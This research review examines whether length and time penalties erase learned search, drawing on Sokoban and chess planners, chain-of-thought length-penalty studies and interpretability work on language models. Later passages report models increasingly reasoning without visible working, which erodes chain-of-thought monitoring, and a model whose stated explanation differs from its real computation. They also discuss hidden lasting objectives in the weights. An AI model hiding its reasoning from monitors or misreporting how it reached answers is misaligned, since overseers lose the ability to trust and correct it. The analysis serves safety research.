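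The researchers guessed that the network was developing better heuristics for when to pause on medium levels. If so, it needed added pauses less because it had become better at pausing on its own. A simpler possibility is that the added pauses had fewer failures left to correct, since the network solved 47.9 percent of medium levels after 100 million moves and 76.6 percent after two billion. If added pauses always corrected one failure in ten, their benefit would fall from 5.2 percentage points to 2.3 without any change in how the network planned. Clearing the path channels at several stages of training would help distinguish these explanations.

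On hard levels, the benefit showed no sign of fading, even though training continued long after most of it had appeared. The full run was almost 30 times as long as that early period, enough for the network to attempt each training level several dozen times. In-context learning, by contrast, faded within a single long run. The comparison is limited because 900,000 levels are hard to memorise, and because training put almost no penalty on large weights, so weight decay was unlikely to weaken a planner that the network seldom needed.

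There is less evidence about network size. Guez and colleagues trained two networks on only 10,000 levels. The smaller one did 33.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on those it had trained on, while the larger one did 6.5 points worse. The extra capacity evidently did not increase memorisation, but the larger network also used about three times as much computation.

Bush and colleagues compared two more designs, both with nine layers of computation per move. One reused a single set of weights nine times, and the other had nine separate sets. After the same amount of training, the network that reused its weights solved 84.9 percent of new levels, while the one with separate weights solved 94.2 percent. With five pauses, the network that reused its weights solved only an additional 0.8 percent of the medium levels, compared with 5.3 percent for the other network. This goes against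 the idea that reusing weights should favour search, though one network of each kind is very little evidence.

Planning may not require layers to share weights. Bush and colleagues also trained a network with 24 separate blocks and no memory between moves. Its plans for the boxes improved until about the tenth block, and its plans for the player until about the sixteenth, so it seemed to plan within a single forward pass. They call this evidence preliminary. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found plans in a similar network, but it had more than twice as many weights as their recurrent one and solved only 59.4 percent of medium levels.

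None of these experiments tests the prediction that a larger network trained the same way would stop searching. A proper test would train networks of widely varying sizes on one game and measure how much each one plans. Ruoss and colleagues varied size widely but measured accuracy and playing strength rather than planning. The Sokoban studies looked for planning, but their recurrent networks had only about a million weights. No one in these studies trained a planner under a steadily rising time penalty.

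### What probes and edits can establish

A probe that predicts future moves doesn't show that a network planned them. If a network had memorised the solution to a level, its activations would identify the level, and a probe could learn to predict every later move from that. Testing on new levels makes memorisation unlikely, but a probe could also predict the moves of a network that followed fixed rules.

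Probes can also pick up information that the network doesn't use. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that earlier probes put weight on channels that merely tended to be active at the same time as the path channels. Edits based on a probe changed the player's next move as intended in 20.7 percent of cases, compared with 53.2 percent for edits to the path channels. For boxes, the gap was small, with 82.5 percent for probe-based edits and 86.3 percent for path-channel edits.

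Successful edits are stronger evidence because they show that changing the plan changes what the network does. They don't show how the network arrived at the plan, since editing a stored route might work just as well. The results also depend on the strength of the edit. An edit that is too weak has no effect, and one that is too strong produces activations that never occurred in training, so the resulting behaviour may not be informative.

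The results also depend on the choice of levels. Bush and colleagues made their main edits on 200 handmade levels of each type. On ordinary hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) could redirect a box as intended in only 49.3 percent of cases. The 82.5 percent figure counts a case as a success if the box could be sent in any one of three other directions. Many failures came from edits that would have trapped the box, and when the researchers stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better route. A planner that kept checking its plan would behave this way, but a network might also do so if its activations for neighbouring squares still contained the old plan.

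Failing to find search is weak evidence that it is absent. In 2024 the researchers probed for a separate value for each possible plan and found none, but they were looking for the wrong thing. In 2025, in a network of the same design, they found competing path fragments whose activations behave partly like values. An account based on the weights avoids some of these problems because it describes what the network does on any board, but researchers have produced one only for a small network whose activations happen to line up with the squares of the game.

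### How narrow these planners are

The Sokoban network plans well on boards like those it trained on but much less well on others. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced its output layers so that it could play on boards of any size. It then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions. In a series of long zigzag levels, it solved every one up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, no matter how long it paused. Pausing longer could also make it fail, as on one level that it solved with up to 16 pauses but not with 32. On another level, it kept trying to put two boxes on the same target.

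Some of these limits come from the strength of the network's weights rather than from its method. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 made longer paths stable, and the network then solved a level 40 squares wide.

Its goal is harder to change. The weights that start each path also direct it towards the targets, so nobody can set the network to leave one box where it is or to bring all the boxes together. A general-purpose search could pursue either goal. Leela's look-ahead is just as specialised, with components that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks. These networks show that ordinary training can produce planning and preserve it through long runs, but they provide little evidence about whether it would produce a planner that can be given new goals.

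## Shorter reasoning and retained general ability in language models

The Sokoban network can plan for only one kind of goal, whereas a language model gets a new goal with every prompt. A model that writes out a chain of thought can use it to search for a way to reach that goal. Asked for two whole numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21, it might write 4 × 6 = 24, 2 × 8 = 16 and 3 × 7 = 21, and then answer 3 and 7. This is search even in the narrow sense, because the model generates candidates and tests them until one passes.

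Every token of that search takes another forward pass, so a penalty on tokens is the closest large-scale counterpart of the time penalty that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind. Developers now apply it to models with billions of weights and a wide range of abilities. But the penalty doesn't cover the computation inside each forward pass. A model can lower its penalty by doing more of the work in its layers, which run in full regardless of what it writes.

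### A penalty on every token

Developers usually add the penalty during reinforcement learning, when the model tries to solve problems with known answers and training makes the best-rewarded responses more likely. A typical reward is

R = C − λL

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens in the response and λ is the penalty for each token. If λ is 0.0001, a correct answer earns 0.9 after 1,000 tokens and 0.6 after 4,000. The extra 3,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points.

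The small model in *Selective Latent Thinking*, Llama-3.2-1B, was trained under a penalty 50 times as large, which made its answers to school mathematics problems much shorter but less accurate. By the formula above, its average reward on those problems still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, so the reward favoured shorter and worse answers. The model lost the largest share of its correct answers on unfamiliar problems. On MultiArith, an easy set that overlapped with its earlier training, it lost about one correct answer in seven, as accuracy fell from 97.8 to 83.9 percent. On GSM-Hard, which was harder and unlike its training data, it lost almost half, as accuracy fell from 15.3 to 8.1 percent.

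That model initially wrote only about 78 tokens per answer, which left little to cut. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) started from DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a slightly larger model that had learned to reason at length by imitating a much larger one. The table gives the 1.5B model's accuracy and average token count on school competition mathematics (MATH-500), a harder mathematics contest (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

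| Further training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4%, 4,777 tokens | 26.7%, 12,571 tokens | 33.2%, 9,474 tokens | 17.3%, 13,139 tokens |
| Rewards with no length penalty | 85.7%, 2,594 tokens | 32.5%, 8,027 tokens | 35.6%, 6,172 tokens | 18.9%, 11,112 tokens |
| Adaptive length penalty | 86.5%, 1,597 tokens | 34.0%, 4,915 tokens | 36.9%, 4,610 tokens | 19.8%, 7,808 tokens |
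| Fixed penalty on each step | 83.7%, 1,276 tokens | 25.2%, 3,264 tokens | 35.8%, 2,961 tokens | 18.3%, 5,477 tokens |

Across all six tests, reinforcement learning with no length penalty made responses a third shorter and raised average accuracy from 42.3 to 45.7 percent. Many of the original tokens can't have been helping. Adding the adaptive penalty removed another third, and accuracy rose slightly, to 46.5 percent. The improvements came mostly from the rest of the training, so comparing only the original model and the penalized one would overstate the penalty's effect.

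The fixed penalty shortened the reasoning further, to less than half the average length reached without a penalty, and accuracy fell back to 42.7 percent. The model lost 2 points on MATH-500 and 7.3 on AIME 2024, but nothing on the science questions. The AIME 2024 drop amounts to only about two of the contest's 30 problems, but the model also lost 3.8 points on AIME 2025. The written steps seem to have helped most on hard mathematics.

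Some of the accuracy that models lose under a length penalty may be avoidable. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, used the simplest penalty, truncation, which cuts a response off at a set length. With improvements to the rest of the training procedure, it shortened responses by over 70 percent and was more accurate than earlier methods for shortening them. *DLER* attributes the usual losses to poor optimization during reinforcement learning rather than to the penalty. If that is right, a drop in accuracy under a length penalty doesn't prove that the deleted reasoning was necessary.

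### Spending tokens where they help

A model under a length penalty could reason less about everything or save its reasoning for problems that need it. The second policy earns more reward, except on problems so hard that reasoning barely helps. If the penalty λ is 0.0001 per token and a chain of thought takes 1,000 tokens, reasoning has to raise the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. It might raise that chance from 95 to 98 percent on an easy question, from 40 to 80 percent on a moderately hard one, and from zero to 2 percent on a very hard one. The best policy is then to reason only about the moderately hard question and answer the other two without reasoning.

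Measurements on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights are consistent with this. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) grouped mathematics questions by how often a model answered them correctly. On questions the model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time, accuracy peaked near the typical length of a correct response, and shorter and longer responses were less accurate. Length made little difference to accuracy on easier or harder questions.

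Training can produce the same pattern. In *SmartThinker* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened its reasoning less and less as problems rose from difficulty level one to four, then shortened it much more at level five, the hardest. Its developers think the model was avoiding wasted reasoning on problems it would probably get wrong anyway. Under other training methods in the same comparison, response length followed difficulty less regularly, so a length penalty doesn't automatically teach a model where its reasoning is useful.

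A model trained to reason more briefly can stop searching by giving up on the hardest problems, a possibility the 2019 hypothesis doesn't mention. It has no heuristic that solves these problems, so nothing replaces the search. A developer who measured only average length and average accuracy might not notice, because the model rarely solved these problems before.

Developers have therefore designed penalties that spare difficult problems. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) had the model attempt each problem several times during training and penalized each token more on problems it usually solved. The model used fewer tokens on easy problems and more on difficult ones, and it did better on the hardest problems than models trained with a uniform penalty. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes several other designs.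 Some penalize long responses less, some apply the penalty only where it is unlikely to reduce accuracy, and one adjusts the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy.

These designs reduce the pressure where search is most useful, so their success is weak evidence about what a harsh, uniform penalty would do. They better reflect the pressure real models are likely to face, because developers want less computation on easy questions but have a strong commercial reason to preserve accuracy on hard ones.

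A model can also carry this habit to unfamiliar material. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) trained a model that can either reason first or answer directly. On GPQA, whose science questions differed from its training data in format and content, its responses became 51 percent shorter and its accuracy was the highest of the methods compared. It answered 31.3 percent of the questions directly and wrote out its reasoning for the rest. Selective search of this kind is easier to preserve under a time penalty.

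A model can even use the tokens it saves to search more, by writing several short chains of thought and choosing among them. The 7-billion-weight DLER model, writing several short responses in parallel, has 28 percent higher accuracy and less delay than DeepSeek-R1-7B, which writes long ones. The experienced four-in-a-row players made a similar trade when they considered fewer moves at each turn and looked further ahead.

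### Training without the written steps

With a length penalty, the model learns during training which reasoning steps it can omit. Developers can also delete steps directly. To multiply 23 by 14, a model might write that 23 × 10 is 230, that 23 × 4 is 92 and that 230 + 92 is 322. Developers can start by training the model on complete solutions like this one, then remove the first line, train until the model is accurate again, and remove the next line. By the end, 322 directly follows the question. At each stage the model has to learn to make up for only one missing step, and the later steps still show what that step should have produced.

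Distillation into direct answers skips the intermediate stages. A model reasons at length about many questions, and the developer keeps only its final answers and trains a second model (or the same one) to give them immediately. AlphaZero's network learns from its tree search in much the same way. The training data omits the reasoning behind each answer, so training rewards anything that reproduces the answer, including a rule that works only on questions like those in the training set.

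A model's fixed number of layers limits how many steps of written reasoning it can learn to do internally in one forward pass. If each step takes two layers and needs the result of the previous step, a 28-layer model can do at most 14 steps per pass. If the written solution had 50 such steps, no amount of training could fit the same procedure into a single pass. The model would have to find a shorter method, memorize the answers or fail.

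Some designs relax that limit. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes *latent* reasoning models, which do extra computation in their hidden states (the lists of numbers that pass between layers) instead of in words. They may loop through the same layers or produce "thought tokens" that have no written form, and they often learn to do this by distilling written reasoning. Their text gets shorter, but they still work through a sequence of steps at run time. Because this kind of distillation removes the words but leaves much of the computation, it isn't compilation in Anderson's sense, where practice merges several steps into one. According to the survey, researchers have done little work on what happens inside these newer models.

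### Stored answers, faster rules and hidden steps

When a model gives the same answers with less written reasoning, it may have stored the answers, learned a faster heuristic, or moved the same reasoning into the forward pass. The compilation claim is true only if one of the first two happened. In the third case, any search would still be there but would be harder to see.

Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 shows the difference. A model could get the same answer in four ways. It could write out 99 additions, recall 5,050 because the sum appears in many textbooks, or use the rule n(n + 1)/2. It could also do the additions in its layers, adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those results in pairs, and so on for seven rounds.

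A model that correctly sums the whole numbers from 1 to 100 without writing out steps may have recalled the answer, used the formula n(n + 1)/2, or added the numbers internally in rounds. Changing the question can help distinguish these methods. If the list runs to 137, recall is unlikely to help, but the formula gives 9,453 and internal addition needs only one more round. If the question then leaves out every multiple of 7, the formula gives the wrong answer unless the model adapts it, while internal addition still works. On a much longer list, internal addition would eventually fail because the model would run out of layers, but the formula would still work. Researchers could change their test questions in this way to find out what a length penalty has done, instead of reporting accuracy on more questions of the same kind.

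The deleted text may also have contributed nothing to the reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) contrasts several hypotheses about where reasoning happens. Under one, it happens in the written words, and the hidden states serve to produce them. Under another, it happens in the hidden states, and the words reveal only part of it. Under a third, models benefit mainly from extra sequential computation, so something other than meaningful text would help about as much if it provided the same amount. A shorter chain of thought reliably means less reasoning only under the first hypothesis.

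Results from models of different sizes suggest that not every written reasoning step is necessary. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion weights could still answer school mathematics problems correctly after a length penalty had removed 90 percent of its reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion weights shortened its responses much less. The developers concluded that the problems were too simple for the larger model to need long reasoning. But they also found that accuracy collapses when responses become too short for a model's ability, so some of the text was necessary. The larger model may have had better rules or more capacity for computation in its layers, but its answers can't show which.

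### Rules inside the forward pass

Researchers have found a good deal of evidence for heuristics inside language models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. They identified the parts of each model that affected the answer, then examined individual *neurons*, the simplest units in a layer.

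Most of the important neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one was active in subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range slightly more likely. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. Many of these rules together make the right answer, such as 158, more likely, though no single rule identifies it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce correct answers, and the researchers could match 91 percent of these to a recognisable type of rule.

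To check that the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that the rule applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and fell less on other problems. The remaining rules could often still produce the answer. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

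Pythia's developers have published copies of it from many points in training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They found no sign of this. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, from 23,000 steps into a run of 143,000, already relied on heuristics. On average, 79 percent of what the heuristics contributed at each stage came from neurons that were still doing the same job at the end of training. In this case, training seems to have built stored rules from the start and then refined them, so there was no earlier method to replace.

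The study provides only limited evidence about search, because subtraction doesn't require search. If the models had used a general algorithm instead of a bag of heuristics, it would have been like the one children learn, which works digit by digit without comparing candidate answers. These models also read any number up to at least several hundred as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues noted that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

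*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mix of rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one group of *features* (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) to estimate that the sum is near 92. Another group works like a stored addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two groups give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones and carried the 1, the method taught in school. A model's written explanation can therefore differ from the computation that produced its answer.

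The model also uses the stored table outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 plus 9 became active when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. One learned heuristic can therefore contribute to tasks that have nothing obvious in common. This makes good performance in an unfamiliar setting weaker evidence of run-time search than it might seem, because the model may be applying a rule it had already learned.

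### Steps and plans inside the forward pass

The same model also combines facts in sequence. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it first activated features for Texas and then used them to produce Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered Sacramento. If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the change should not have had this effect. They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the answer drew on both a stored association and a short computation.

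Their best evidence of planning comes from rhymed verse. The model had to continue a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made it end the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The same intervention at any other point had no effect on the ending.

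In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. It often restructured the whole line to fit the new ending. This is much closer to planning than the arithmetic is, because the model holds several possible endings in advance and one of them guides the words before it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their method missed some of the plans. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they describe are ones where it worked. They also didn't show that the model compares "rabbit" and "habit" by how good a line each would make. The two rhyming words could instead compete for activation, much as path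 fragments do in the Sokoban network.

Planning of this kind is also far from universal. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied rhyming couplets in three families of openly available models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when the researchers replaced those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information there. In the other models it did not affect what they wrote, so a probe alone would have suggested planning where this test found none.

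### Harder problems with no written working

According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models learn to reason without writing out the steps only late in training, and only if they are large. In one test, models had to find a person's year of birth by way of a second person. Every model scored at least 99 percent on the one-step version, but most did little better than guess on the two-step version. The difficulty therefore lay in doing two steps without writing down the first. Only transformers with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens reached about 50 percent on the two-step version, and their advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

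In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

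Length penalties are probably not the main cause. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model (the model before any reinforcement learning) has lower *perplexity*, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong link between perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain of thought.

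Ordinary training on text gives a reason to expect the link. People often write "17 × 24 = 408" without the working, so a model predicting 408 has only the forward passes up to that point to work it out. To predict such text better, the model has to do more inside its layers. Because its compute budget is fixed, training rewards it for getting more out of the layers it has. Its score improves equally whether it does this with better rules or with more hidden steps.

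Changes in design may contribute too. Wang and colleagues found that some design changes also improve unwritten reasoning, and draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers. For a looped model, the number of written tokens is a poor measure of computation. A model that runs a 50-layer block once per token and writes 1,000 tokens runs 50,000 layers. A second model that runs the same block four times per token and writes 250 tokens also runs 50,000. Under a length penalty, the second model would count as four times as efficient.

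Models have nevertheless improved faster when they can reason in writing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how long people need for the tasks that models can do without a chain of thought. In an earlier study of software tasks by Kwa and colleagues, where models could reason in writing, this length doubled every 182 days. Without a chain of thought, it doubled about half as fast. At those rates, the length of tasks would grow about 16-fold in two years with written reasoning and about fourfold without it. The two studies used different tasks, but Redwood Research attributes the gap to written reasoning, which it says produced most improvements since GPT-4. So models are learning to do more in a single pass, but they increasingly depend on written reasoning for their longest tasks.

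Stored answers are unlikely to explain success on a new 40-minute problem. Redwood Research acknowledges that some of its test questions involve factual recall, but thinks the overall trend mostly reflects reasoning. Both its figures and the institute's measure only what models get right, so they cannot show whether models succeed through better heuristics or hidden steps.

### Solving problems that nobody had solved

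In 2026 AI systems proved or disproved several mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The systems could not have recalled the answers from their training data, and they are unlikely to have followed a routine method, because specialists would already have tried it. These results are therefore better evidence of general problem solving than any test made of questions with known solutions.

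It is harder to say how far heuristics could get on their own. If a system's first idea for each step of a proof were right 99 percent of the time, it would complete a 500-step proof without a mistake in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. If it also caught and corrected nine in ten of its mistakes, it would succeed about 60 percent of the time. Success on long, unfamiliar problems therefore suggests a process that tries things, notices failures and changes course. This is search in johnswentworth's broad sense, and a system that can do it in both topology and algorithms comes close to what he calls general-purpose search.

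The search may happen outside the network, though. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of writing a correct proof on each attempt and never compares ideas. A separate program that runs it 3,000 times and checks every result will find a correct proof about 95 percent of the time. The whole system searches effectively, but the selection happens in code that programmers wrote, as it did when Ruoss and colleagues' program compared chess moves.

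Solving an open problem does not require general ability either. In 1966 Lander and Parkin used a computer to disprove Euler's conjecture that a fifth power is never the sum of only four other fifth powers. Their program, which could do nothing but search for such sums, found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. The recent results are different because they cover a wider range of problems and come from models that also write software and answer questions about medicine.

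An internal optimizer also needs an objective, which in these cases comes from the prompt. A model asked to prove a statement looks for a proof, but it would have looked for a counterexample if the prompt had asked for one. A model that generates and tests candidates in its chain of thought arguably meets the 2019 definition while it works on the problem, with a goal that anyone can read. The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a temporary goal, lasting one line of verse.

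The safety concern is mainly about an objective that stays in the weights and affects behaviour whatever the prompt says. Success in mathematics does not rule out such an objective, since a model might solve a problem because doing so served its own aim. To find a lasting objective, researchers would have to look for the same preference across unrelated tasks, especially where it conflicts with the instructions. They could then try to locate it inside the network and test whether a single edit to it changes the model's choices in all of those tasks.
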